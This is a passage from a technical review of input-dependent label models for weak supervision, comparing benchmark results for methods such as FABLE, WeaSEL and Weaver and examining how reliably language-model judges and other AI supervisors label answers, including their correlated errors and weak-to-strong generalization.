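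However, it doesn't show where the label model is wrong. The rules outvote the worker on some comments under tutorials, which make up 12.5% of all comments. The dataset-wide error rates are compatible with the worker being right on all of these or none, so the interval for this group runs from 0% to 100%. The guarantee covers any group, even a single input, but it concerns the group's average label and may not be informative for a small group. Álvarez and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with wide intervals when there are few sources.

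Error rates measured within the region would help. If each rule were known to be wrong on exactly 50% of comments under tutorials and the worker on 20%, the interval for the chance that the rules' label is right would shrink to between 0% and 40%, and following the worker would clearly be better. But with rates estimated from 100 gold labels from tutorials, and margins of one standard error, the upper end rises to 58%. Checking the rules directly against the same labels could give a clearer answer. The rules would outvote the worker on about 25 of the 100 comments and be right on about five of those.

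Intervals based on standard errors contained the true share in every published experiment. But a margin of one standard error covers a single source's true error rate only about two thirds of the time, and one of the datasets has 36 sources, so the theorem gives no strong guarantee at that margin. Álvarez and colleagues also derive label probabilities that minimise the worst-case loss and always lie inside the intervals. These had the lowest calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies), or tied for it, on six of eight datasets. However, the comparison isn't even, because most of the competing methods didn't use the 100 gold labels.

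One of their results is especially useful when people have checked only one source in a region. The error rates of two sources can't differ by more than the rate at which they disagree. In a two-class task, the two error rates must also add up to at least that rate, since one source is wrong whenever they disagree. The phrase rule contradicts the worker on half the comments under tutorials. If gold labels show that the worker is wrong on 20% of those comments, the phrase rule must be wrong on between 30% and 70%. This range is wide, but it holds even if the two sources share errors.

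## How much do input-dependent models improve results?

The papers on these models report gains, but they use different datasets, amounts of gold data and measures. The FABLE paper has the broadest comparison on shared data. Zhang and colleagues ran ten label models on eleven datasets, used no gold labels for tuning, and scored each model on the same inputs they had fitted it to. Three of the ten models (FABLE, Denoise and WeaSEL) use the input. EBCC is the closest to a version of FABLE that ignores the input.

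| Dataset | Majority vote | EBCC | FABLE | Denoise | WeaSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 68.0 |
| YouTube (spam comments) | 80.7 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| SMS (spam messages) | 32.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 63.2 | 23.9 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 0.0 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 73.4 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Commercial (TV frames) | 84.2 | 76.4 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 0.0 |
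| Tennis (video frames) | 83.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 19.7 | 77.3 |
| TREC (types of question) | 52.4 | 46.9 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 27.6 |
| SemEval (relations in web text) | 78.4 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 67.1 | 30.2 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 48.0 | 33.8 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 31.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 63.9 | 55.9 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 25.0 |
| Published average | 66.6 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 46.7 |

(F1 for the first seven datasets, which have two classes, and accuracy for the others.)

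FABLE has the highest average, 2 points above majority vote, but it beats majority vote on only six of the eleven datasets. Its lead comes from SMS and YouTube. Without those two datasets, majority vote averages 68.8 and FABLE 68.6. Zhang and colleagues write that FABLE is best or second-best on most datasets, but in their full table it ranks that high on five of the eleven.

FABLE's advantage over EBCC is larger, at about 7 points, and half of it comes from CDR alone. FABLE gained more than 6 points over EBCC on five datasets: CDR, ChemProt, Commercial, AG News and TREC. On all five, EBCC did worse than majority vote, and FABLE beat majority vote by an average of only 0.3 points. On SMS and YouTube, where FABLE easily beats majority vote, EBCC gets most of the same gain without using the text (15.6 of 16.0 points on SMS and 5.8 of 7.8 on YouTube). The features seem to help mainly by keeping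 the mixture model from failing badly, and less by adding information about where sources are right. Even this benefit may not come entirely from the features, since FABLE's unusually strong prior could also prevent such failures.

Denoise is far ahead on SMS and IMDB but does very poorly on Tennis, and its average is below that of majority vote. Its lead on SMS probably comes from its second classifier, which can label messages that no rule matches.

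WeaSEL did worst. Its F1 was zero on four datasets, which means it didn't correctly identify any positive examples in them. Its 66.7 on Yelp is what a model gets by calling every review positive when half of them are, and its 25.0 on AG News is what a model gets by always choosing the same one of four equally common topics. It therefore seems to have put everything in one class on at least six datasets. The published average of 46.7 leaves out the four zeros, and including them lowers it to 29.7 over all eleven datasets.

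### WeaSEL's own results

By contrast, Rühling Cachay and colleagues reported that WeaSEL had the highest F1 on four of five tasks and nearly matched Snorkel on the fifth. All the scores below are for the same end model, trained on labels obtained in different ways.

| Source of the training labels | Spouse | ProfTeacher | IMDB, 136 rules | IMDB, 12 rules | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold validation labels only | 20.4 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 84.2 |
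| Majority vote | 40.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 84.2 |
| Snorkel | 48.8 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 80.5 |
| Triplet method (mean) | 49.9 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| WeaSEL | 52.0 | 87.0 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 86.6 |
| True labels for the whole training set | not available | 90.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 92.9 |

The 6.1-point gain that the paper highlights on Amazon is over Snorkel, the best competing label model. WeaSEL beats majority vote by only 2.4 points. Training the end model only on the 500 gold labels that Rühling Cachay and colleagues set aside for validation also gives a score of 84.2. In the ablation, removing the reviews from the encoder's input did not change the Amazon result, so that result does not depend on them. The best evidence for input-dependent weights is the small gain from the features on ProfTeacher and on IMDB with 12 rules. On Spouse, WeaSEL leads by 2.0 points, and each of the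 two methods has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tested WeaSEL on LabelMe, a set of images labeled by crowd workers. With the usual cross-entropy loss, WeaSEL reached 82.5% accuracy and Snorkel 82.9%. With a loss based on mutual information, which an earlier crowdsourcing method introduced, WeaSEL reached 86.4% and Snorkel 85.2%. For both methods, changing the loss affected accuracy more than switching to the other method.

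### Why the two papers disagree

Gold labels are probably the main reason. Rühling Cachay and colleagues used 250 to 2,811 of them per task to choose the learning rate, the decision threshold and when to stop training. They saw degenerate solutions only when training went on too long. For users without a validation set, they recommend lowering the constant $\tau$, which controls how concentrated the weights are, to 1/3 or less. Their standard setting was apparently 1, and lowering it to 1/4 reduced performance by 0.3 to 3.4 points in their ablation.

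Zhang and colleagues ran every competing method at its default settings because they assumed that no gold labels exist. If WeaSEL's default $\tau$ was 1, they tested it under the conditions its developers warn about. In that case, the zeros are evidence that WeaSEL is fragile without gold labels or a careful choice of $\tau$, but not that input-dependent weights are worse than a majority vote. A user would also notice this failure without gold labels, because the model would never predict spam.

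The two papers also use different evaluations. Zhang and colleagues evaluate on the inputs used for fitting, where a label model can use the sources' votes. Rühling Cachay and colleagues evaluate the end model on held-out inputs, which it labels from the features alone. This difference matters a great deal when sources rarely vote. On Spouse, only 25.8% of the training examples have any votes, so a label model has no basis for labeling the rest.

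SMS is an extreme case. In FABLE's test, the pseudolabels from MeTaL, the label model in later versions of Snorkel, had an F1 of 32.3. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also ran MeTaL on SMS, but then trained a large language model on the output, and that model had an F1 of 97.7 on test data. Training on labels from a weighted majority vote instead gave 98.0. FABLE's 16-point lead over majority vote on the pseudolabels may therefore matter little to someone who then trains an end model, at least on this dataset.

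### A common testbed

FABLE's eleven datasets come from the WRENCH benchmark, whose paper has the same first author, Jieyu Zhang. WRENCH was created partly because papers used the same dataset name for different problems. IMDB, for example, has 5 labeling functions in WRENCH but 12 or 136 in the WeaSEL paper. WRENCH provides a fixed set of data and votes for each of 22 datasets. Fourteen are for classification and eight are for sequence tagging, in which a model marks the words that name, for instance, a person or a disease.

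Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared 83 combinations of label model and end model on the classification tasks and found that none was consistently the best. Denoise was the only method they tested that used the input to combine votes. It made the top three on one of the fourteen datasets, Commercial, where it scored 91.3 and a logistic regression trained on majority votes scored 90.6. For classification, they recommended trying MeTaL and majority vote first.

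Input-dependent models did better on sequence tagging. The conditional hidden Markov model (CHMM), which combines the votes with BERT embeddings of the text, had the highest average F1 of the eight label models, at 66.3, compared with 64.4 for majority vote. Zhang, Yu and colleagues concluded that data-dependent label models are a promising direction. However, training an end model on the labels shrinks the gain over majority vote to about half a point with an LSTM and less than a point with BERT.

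CHMM's results follow the same pattern as FABLE's. CHMM beats the ordinary hidden Markov model, which ignores the embeddings, by about 5 points on average. Nine tenths of that gain comes from four datasets on which the ordinary model did worse than majority vote.

Later benchmarks have not settled the question. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced BoxWRENCH, a set of text tasks with more classes, less balanced data or a need for expert knowledge. The paper compared four methods, none of which lets accuracy vary with the input. The two oldest, majority vote and Dawid–Skene, did better than Snorkel and FlyingSquid.

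Their work on ChemProt is still relevant because they put some of the input dependence into the rules by hand. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, they changed seven labeling functions to account for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text. They also fixed crude keywords, such as a rule for "not" that fired on "notable", and dropped functions that did badly on a small labeled sample. Coverage on the test set fell from 86% to 81%, and the precision of the resulting labels rose from 55% to 63%. By comparison, FABLE's pseudolabels for ChemProt were 0.4 points more accurate than a majority vote. The two measures differ, and the manual changes needed gold labels and expert time, but making rules abstain where they are unreliable seems to have helped more than estimating their reliability afterwards.

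### How many gold labels make the approach unnecessary?

If a small number of gold labels gives an equally good classifier, the choice of label model hardly matters. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think*, using five ways of training a language model on weak labels across eight WRENCH datasets. The trained models beat the weak labels when the researchers used gold validation labels to choose training settings, but the models were at best barely better than the weak labels when the researchers chose settings using weak labels or at random.

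COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, outperformed a model trained directly on the gold validation labels when there were fewer than five per class. With 10 to 20 per class, direct training was usually as good or better on the classification tasks. None of the methods tested estimates where individual sources are reliable, so the result doesn't rule out that a better label model would change how many gold labels direct training needs to catch up.

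A fairer use of both kinds of data is to train on the weak labels first and continue on the gold ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues repeated that experiment on six of the datasets:

| Dataset (classes) | 5 gold labels per class, alone | With weak labels first | 50 gold labels per class, alone | With weak labels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (2) | 76.7 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| IMDB (2) | 63.0 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
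| AG News (4) | 76.9 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| TREC (6) | 60.3 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| SemEval (9) | 74.7 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
| ChemProt (10) | 42.0 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 73.7 |

(SemEval has too few validation examples for 50 per class, so its last two columns must rest on about 20.)

With 5 gold labels per class, the weak labels add 5 to 21 points. With 50, they add nothing on three datasets and 2 to 6 points on the others. On IMDB, 50 per class is 100 reviews, and the resulting accuracy is 86.8%. WeaSEL's much smaller end model reached about the same score, an F1 of 86.7, with true labels for all 25,000 training reviews. A better pretrained model thus made up for a 250-fold difference in the number of labels, which no label model in these tables comes close to doing.

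Weak supervision looks more useful on the newer tasks. On Banking77 and Amazon31, training on gold labels alone takes more than 1,000 of them to match the accuracy reached with weak labels. But Banking77 sorts bank customers' requests into 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are only 13 per class, which is similar to what Zhu and colleagues found. On Amazon31, which has 31 product categories, the gap is already small with about 730 gold labels, when accuracy is 71.0% with weak labels and 70.0% without. The benefit is clearest on Banking77 with very few gold labels. Weak labels raise accuracy from 23.6% to 56.5% with about 60 gold labels, which is less than one per class, and from 57.1% to 75.2% with 250.

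Another alternative is to have a language model label the data directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-4o did poorly on ChemProt and on a task about unfair contract terms, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current models' performance.

Zhu and colleagues also varied which gold labels they used. Performance was best when around 50% of the gold labels agreed with the weak labels, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did. Gold labels are therefore most useful for examples whose weak labels are wrong. A label model that could reliably identify those examples would help even if its pseudolabels were no better than a majority vote, because people could use it to choose what to label.

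### Testing the local accuracies themselves

None of these benchmark tables shows whether a model can do that, because they score the final labels, and a model can get those right with poor estimates of the sources' accuracies. In the two-region spam example, suppose a model estimates the worker's accuracy at 65% in both regions, and each rule's accuracy at 70% under music videos and 55% under tutorials. Most of these estimates are off by 15 or 20 points. But the model still follows the rules when they outvote the worker under music videos, and it follows the worker under tutorials. It labels 87.7% of comments correctly, the same as if it knew every accuracy.

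A label model can also score well for reasons unrelated to the local accuracies of its sources. Its score may come from the class balance of a cluster, as Liger's partly does, or from a classifier that reads the text.

A direct test would compare each source's estimated accuracy in a region with its true accuracy there. Chen and colleagues already distinguish the two in Liger's theory. The test could work as follows:

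1. Choose the regions before fitting the model, and don't use the model's own clusters. Otherwise the test can't detect variation inside a cluster.
2. Fit the label model without gold labels and average its local accuracy estimates for each source over the inputs in each region on which that source votes. Call the result $\hat p_i(R)$.
3. Use gold labels to count the fraction of those votes that are correct, $f_i(R)$, out of $n_i(R)$ votes.
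4. Average the squared difference over all sources and regions, after subtracting the part that chance alone would produce:

$$\big(\hat p_i(R) - f_i(R)\big)^2 - \frac{f_i(R)\,\big(1 - f_i(R)\big)}{n_i(R) - 1}.$$

The correction in the last step matters for small regions, where chance would make even a perfect estimate look wrong.

The natural baseline for the result is each source's true average accuracy over the whole dataset. In the spam example, using these averages (70% for each rule and 80% for the worker) gives a root-mean-square error of 16 points across the two regions, while the standard label model's estimates give 18. An input-dependent model has to get below 16 to show that its estimates contain useful information about where each source is accurate. The model in the example above, with its perfect choice of labels, would only get to 15.

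This test suits Liger, which outputs accuracies. FABLE's strong prior distorts the absolute values of its scores, and WeaSEL's weights aren't accuracies, so for these two it would be fairer to test how each ranks the sources. The test would check whether, when two sources disagree on an input, the one with the higher score is right more often than the one with the higher average accuracy.

The main drawback is the number of gold labels needed. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* gives a rule of thumb that estimating one source's accuracy to within $E$ with 95% confidence takes about $1/E^2$ labeled votes, or 400 for an error of 5 points. A source that votes on 16% of inputs, like the average rule in the YouTube task, would need 2,500 gold-labeled inputs in every region to supply 400 votes, which is more than the 1,956 comments in the whole YouTube dataset.

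Larger benchmarks already have enough labels to run the test without new annotation. AG News has 120,000 articles, Commercial has 81,105 video frames and Yelp has 38,000 reviews. FABLE's code is public as part of WRENCH.

For the WRENCH benchmark, Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated keyword rules for Yelp and YouTube, used gold labels to measure each rule's accuracy in different clusters of the data, and selected the rules whose accuracy varied most. They then ran standard label models on these rules. The models' performance differed much more than it did on the most accurate rules, and data programming, MeTaL and FlyingSquid did clearly better than the simpler methods. Estimating one accuracy per source can evidently still be useful when the true accuracy varies. But they scored only the final labels, and none of the label models used the input. Running Liger or FABLE on the same rules and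 comparing their estimates with the measured accuracies would test whether these models correctly estimate where each rule can be trusted.

Chance alone can make a rule's accuracy appear to vary between clusters. If a rule is right 80% of the time in every cluster and casts 50 votes in each, its measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. This variation is larger when there are fewer votes, so selecting the rules that vary most favours rules with few votes. The measured accuracies should come from inputs that were not used to select the rules.

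The test should also report error separately for regions where a source is right less than half the time. Neither Liger nor WeaSEL can represent such a source, so the error averaged over all regions could be small even if both models relied on a source where its votes were usually wrong.

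## What can these models say about where an AI supervisor is reliable?

Developers often use one language model to grade or label another's output, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. A label model can treat this supervision as a labeling task. The input is a question and an answer, the hidden label is whether the answer is correct, and each supervisor is a source that votes. A supervisor can be a language model prompted to act as a judge, a human rater, or an automatic check such as a test suite. A check that applies only to some answers abstains on the rest. For example, the proof assistant Lean can verify a formal proof with certainty, but it abstains on most answers because they aren't formal proofs.

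Methods that need embeddings can conveniently take them from the supervised model itself. But if that model has already learned from the supervisor's labels, its embeddings may place two answers close together because the supervisor treats them alike, even if one is right and the other wrong.

### One judge has nothing to agree with

A single judge's votes aren't enough to estimate how often it is right on any kind of question. That requires gold labels or other sources to compare it with. Running the same judge with several prompts produces votes to compare, but their agreement mostly measures how consistent the judge is. If a model mistakes a confident tone for correctness, rewording the prompt probably won't fix that.

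Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried two ways of getting more votes. Collecting several scores from each model, with different prompts or more random sampling, improved results modestly. Adding different models helped more, though the benefit shrank as the number of models grew, which the researchers attribute to biases that the models share on hard examples.

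### Two related judges and one independent check

A hypothetical example shows how such shared biases affect local estimates. A company grades answers with two model judges from the same developer and an automatic check that recomputes the final result. Short calculations make up 80% of the questions, and long derivations make up the other 20%. Half of the answers to each kind are correct.

On short calculations, each judge is right 90% of the time and the check 80%, with independent errors. On long derivations, the check is still right 80% of the time, but the judges can't follow the argument and go by how polished the answer looks. Going by polish gives the right verdict 60% of the time. Each judge independently gives the opposite verdict on 5% of answers, so each is right 59% of the time.

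With unlimited data and a perfect split between the two kinds of question, the agreements on long derivations are 0.81 between the judges and 0.108 between either judge and the check. The triplet method then gives

$$a_{\text{judge}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.108}{0.108}} = 0.9, \qquad a_{\text{check}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.108 \times 0.108}{0.81}} = 0.12.$$

| Questions | Each judge, true accuracy | Each judge, estimate | Check, true accuracy | Check, estimate |
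|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short calculations | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Long derivations | 59% | 95% | 80% | 56% |
| All questions pooled | 84% | 91% | 80% | 75% |

The local estimates rate the judges as more reliable on long derivations than on short calculations, when they are actually less reliable. The pooled estimate is also too high, but it is less harmful. When both judges accept a long derivation and the check rejects it, the local model gives the judges' verdict a probability of over 99%, but that verdict is right 27% of the time.

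The judges outvote the check on 17% of short calculations and 40% of long derivations, so anyone comparing the two rates would notice that something had changed. But the votes don't show whether the judges or the check is at fault, because judges with an accuracy of 95% and a check with an accuracy of 56% would produce exactly the same votes on long derivations.

Nobody has run all the models from the earlier sections on a case like this. The percentages below follow from the models' formulas, and the other entries are inferences from how each method learns.

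| Approach | Likely result for the judges on long derivations |
|---|---|
| One accuracy per source | 91%, the same as for every other question |
| Slicing function for long derivations | No accuracy estimate; an end model trained on the pseudolabels learns to reward polish there |
| Socratic learning | Little disagreement to detect, if the end model can recognise polish |
| Liger with perfect clusters | 95% |
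| FABLE | Probably a high accuracy |
| WeaSEL | A high weight relative to the check, if the end model can recognise polish |
| ImplyLoss and ASTRA | Less trust, if enough of their gold labels come from long derivations |
| Confidence intervals | Between 35% and 75%, if gold labels have established the check's error rate there |

FABLE could represent the truth by using one pattern for answers whose polish matches their correctness and another for answers whose polish doesn't. However, this explanation would fit the votes no better than one with two excellent judges and a poor check, and FABLE's prior favours explanations in which sources are usually right. If ImplyLoss or ASTRA had 100 gold labels spread evenly over the questions, about 20 would be for long derivations, and each judge would be wrong on about eight of those.

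The interval comes from the earlier bound on two sources' error rates. Each judge contradicts the check on 44.6% of long derivations and the check is wrong on 20%, so each judge is wrong on between 24.6% and 64.6%. This rules out the estimate of 95%. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* also allows sources that output probabilities, so a judge's score can enter the calculation without a cut-off. The paper suggests checking the pseudolabels that a label model gives a probability above 0.9. If the interval for that group runs from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.9 is a poor threshold for treating labels as correct.

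Changing the sources works better than changing the label model. Suppose the company replaces the second judge with another check that is right 75% of the time ($a = 0.5$) and whose errors are unrelated to those of the other sources. On long derivations, the remaining judge has an agreement of 0.108 with the original check and 0.09 with the new one, and the two checks have an agreement of 0.30 with each other. The formula then gives $\sqrt{0.108 \times 0.09 / 0.30} = 0.18$ for the judge, which corresponds to its true accuracy of 59%. With 1,000 unlabeled derivations, the standard error is about 2 points.

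### Combining model judges in practice

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a label model called Weaver for the task of picking the best of many answers. A language model writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 other models score each answer. Some of these are judges, which give a yes-or-no verdict. The others are reward models, which developers train to output a number for how good an answer is. Weaver then works as follows:

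1. Rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and turn each into a vote for "correct" or "incorrect" with a threshold.
2. Drop the models that nearly always vote the same way, unless the share of correct answers makes that plausible.
3. Estimate two accuracies for each remaining model, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, from how often each pair of models agrees.
4. Combine the votes with Bayes' rule and pick the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

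Gold labels for about 1% of the questions set the thresholds and the share of correct answers.

On four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the first answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 68.4% of the time on average. Taking the most common of the 100 answers raised this to 72.2%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reached 87.7% with Weaver. A perfect selector could have scored only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the answers was right.

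This is strong evidence that a label model can combine AI supervisors usefully, though the estimated weights are only part of the reason. Weaver beat a simple average of the models' scores by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the benchmark. In separate tests, dropping the models with extreme voting rates raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2%, and using gold labels for 5% of the questions instead of a fixed threshold raised it from 79.0% to 87.5%.

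In its main form, Weaver assumes that each model's accuracies are the same on every question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried local accuracies by sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into equal groups and fitting a separate Weaver model to each group. They measured difficulty by the share of each question's 100 answers that were correct. This requires gold labels for every question, so the experiment tests whether local accuracies help someone who already knows the regions. It has an advantage over the tests of Liger because Weaver compares answers to the same question. Those answers all belong to the same group, so the group's share of correct answers can't directly determine which one Weaver picks, and any gain has to come from the weights or the thresholds.

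| Benchmark | First answer | 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 78.0 | 93.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| GPQA | 42.9 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Average | 68.4 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 79.3 |

(Percentage of questions with a correct final choice, for answers from the 70B model and with thresholds set before grouping.)

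Grouping helped only once, with two groups on MMLU Pro. With five groups on MATH 500, Weaver was only about 3 points better than taking the first answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that large models behave similarly on easy and hard questions, which would explain why grouping doesn't help but not why it makes results worse.

The way they formed the groups may be to blame. If two models are conditionally independent, their votes have the covariance

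$$\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_1 J_2,$$

with votes coded as 0 and 1. Here $\pi$ is the share of correct answers, and $J$ is a model's accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on incorrect ones, minus 1. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when half of the answers are correct but only 0.03 when 97% are. On MATH 500, at least 90% of the answers were correct for 61% of the questions, so about three of the five groups would contain almost nothing but correct answers. Sorting by difficulty may therefore remove much of the signal that Weaver needs. Groups based on topic might do better, but the experiment didn't include them.

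With an 8B model writing the answers and other small models judging them, the average rose from 70.0% to 74.8%. Both the thresholds and the groups changed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much local accuracies contributed. Giving each reward model its own threshold in each group raised the average further, to 77.0%, so the thresholds mattered. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that the quality of small judges varies more between questions, which makes it more plausible that local accuracies help there.

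*Smoothie* (2024) estimates a quality score $\theta_i(x)$ for each of several language models on each input, without gold labels, and sends the input to the model with the highest score. The global version estimates the scores from all $n$ inputs, and the local version uses fewer than $n$. The scores rate models that write answers, so using the same idea to rate judges is an analogy that would need its own test.

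### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

The two invented judges share a weak spot by construction. Real models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
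|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

A random-guessing baseline underestimates how often even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But shared errors violate a label model's assumption of conditional independence whether they come from shared training or from a plausible wrong answer.

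Kim and colleagues found that using judges from different companies reduces the overlap between their errors less than one might hope. On Helm, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2 points more often than comparable models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 14 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, a shared company had a larger effect than higher accuracy, about 7 points compared with 5, and a shared architecture had an effect of about 8 points. In both datasets, choosing the most accurate models as judges tends to increase the overlap between their errors.

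Some pairs of models make the same mistakes for no apparent reason. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer could therefore pick two judges that seem unrelated and get almost the same votes from both.

Their measure doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong about the same answer must have given the same verdict. A more suitable measure is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take as their starting point:

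$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Goel and colleagues' CAPA extends this measure to questions with more than two options, where different wrong answers count as disagreement, and to models that output probabilities. For hard verdicts on a two-class task, CAPA equals error consistency.

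In that case the measure has a simple connection to the triplet method. Two judges agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2] - a_1a_2}{1 - a_1a_2}.$$

The numerator is the surplus agreement that the triplet method wrongly attributes to accuracy. Computing it requires the true accuracies, which require gold labels. For the two invented judges, $k$ is 0 on short calculations, 0.80 on long derivations and 0.40 over the whole dataset. A moderate average can therefore hide a region where two judges are almost copies of each other.

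A similar caution applies to Weaver, whose 70B-scale models had an average correlation of only 0.027 between their scores. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take low correlation as a sign of diversity, but it may also partly reflect how weak the individual models are. If two models are conditionally independent, the correlation between their scores is the product of each one's correlation with the truth, so an average of 0.027 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.17 between a typical model's scores and whether the answer is correct. The low average also doesn't exclude strong overlap between models on particular kinds of question.

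AI judges also tend to favor models whose errors resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. The bias extended beyond model families. For every judge, the correlation between its scores and its similarity to the graded model was between 0.35 and 0.65, even after controlling for accuracy.

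Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because, where its own answer was wrong, it marked their correct answers as wrong. They recommend using gold labels to calibrate error rates for each judge-model pair.

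Goel and colleagues also report that frontier models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. The models in both papers date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current judges. Neither paper's headline figures break down the overlap in errors by kind of question, and a local label model would need that breakdown.

### When a student corrects its supervisor

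A model that learns from a supervisor's labels may correct some of the supervisor's errors, even if nobody can identify those errors. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers reported as early as 2006 that a student can outperform its teacher, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* documented this widely for language models in 2023.

The theory that Lang and colleagues published in 2024 states when to expect it. They divide the inputs into regions in which the true label is constant, and write $\alpha$ for the supervisor's error rate in a region, which must be below one half. The key quantity is an expansion constant $c$. Take any sufficiently large set $U$ of correctly labeled inputs on which the student is right and treats neighbours alike. Expansion requires that

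$$\Pr(\text{input has a neighbour in } U \mid \text{wrongly labeled}) > c\,\Pr(\text{input is in } U \mid \text{correctly labeled}).$$

In other words, a large set of correctly labeled inputs must have many wrongly labeled neighbours. If the student also doesn't stray too far from the supervisor's labels, its true error rate in the region is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho \;+\; D \;+\; \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac32 c\right),$$

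where $\rho$ is the share of inputs whose neighbours the student doesn't all treat alike, and $D$ is the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of a region, and the student treats all neighbours alike and corrects every error. The student then disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of inputs. The bound on the student's error rate is 13% with $c = 0.9$, 25% with $c = 0.5$, and 40% with $c = 0$. The student's real error rate is zero in all three cases, so the bound is loose. Here it guarantees an improvement over the supervisor only when $c$ exceeds two thirds.

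In the earlier experiment on film reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. A tighter version of the bound on the student's error was 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, compared with supervisor error rates of 11% and 33%. The bound was therefore below the supervisor's error rate only for negative reviews, the class on which the student did improve. This supports the theory, but the result comes from one pair of keyword rules, one linear classifier and an approximate search for the worst-case $c$.

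If the theory applies to AI supervisors, errors that fill a whole region are still the hardest to correct, as they were for Socratic learning. On long derivations, a polished wrong answer's neighbours are mostly other polished wrong answers that the judges also accept, so $c$ is close to zero and the bound gives no guarantee. We also can't use the theory to locate a supervisor's failures without gold labels, because measuring $c$ requires knowing which labels are wrong.

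*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the same theory and attributes the benefit to "overlap" points, which are inputs that contain both a pattern the weak supervisor can use and a harder one that only the strong student can learn. In the invented case, a long derivation would be an overlap point if the judges could grade it by some simple and valid test. The student could then use the correct label to learn what a sound argument looks like, which it could not do in a region without overlap points.

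Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong student language models on weaker models' annotations, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. If models' mistakes continue to become more alike, supervisors and students will correct fewer of each other's mistakes. But the experiment compares whole tasks, so it doesn't show which of a supervisor's labels a student will correct within a task.

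### Keeping the labels that match their neighbours'

Another option is to discard doubtful labels before the student sees them. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, did this with the cut statistic, which scores each pseudolabel by how well it matches the pseudolabels of similar inputs. It works as follows:

1. Connect each input to its 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Give each connection a weight $w_{ij}$ that is larger for closer neighbours.
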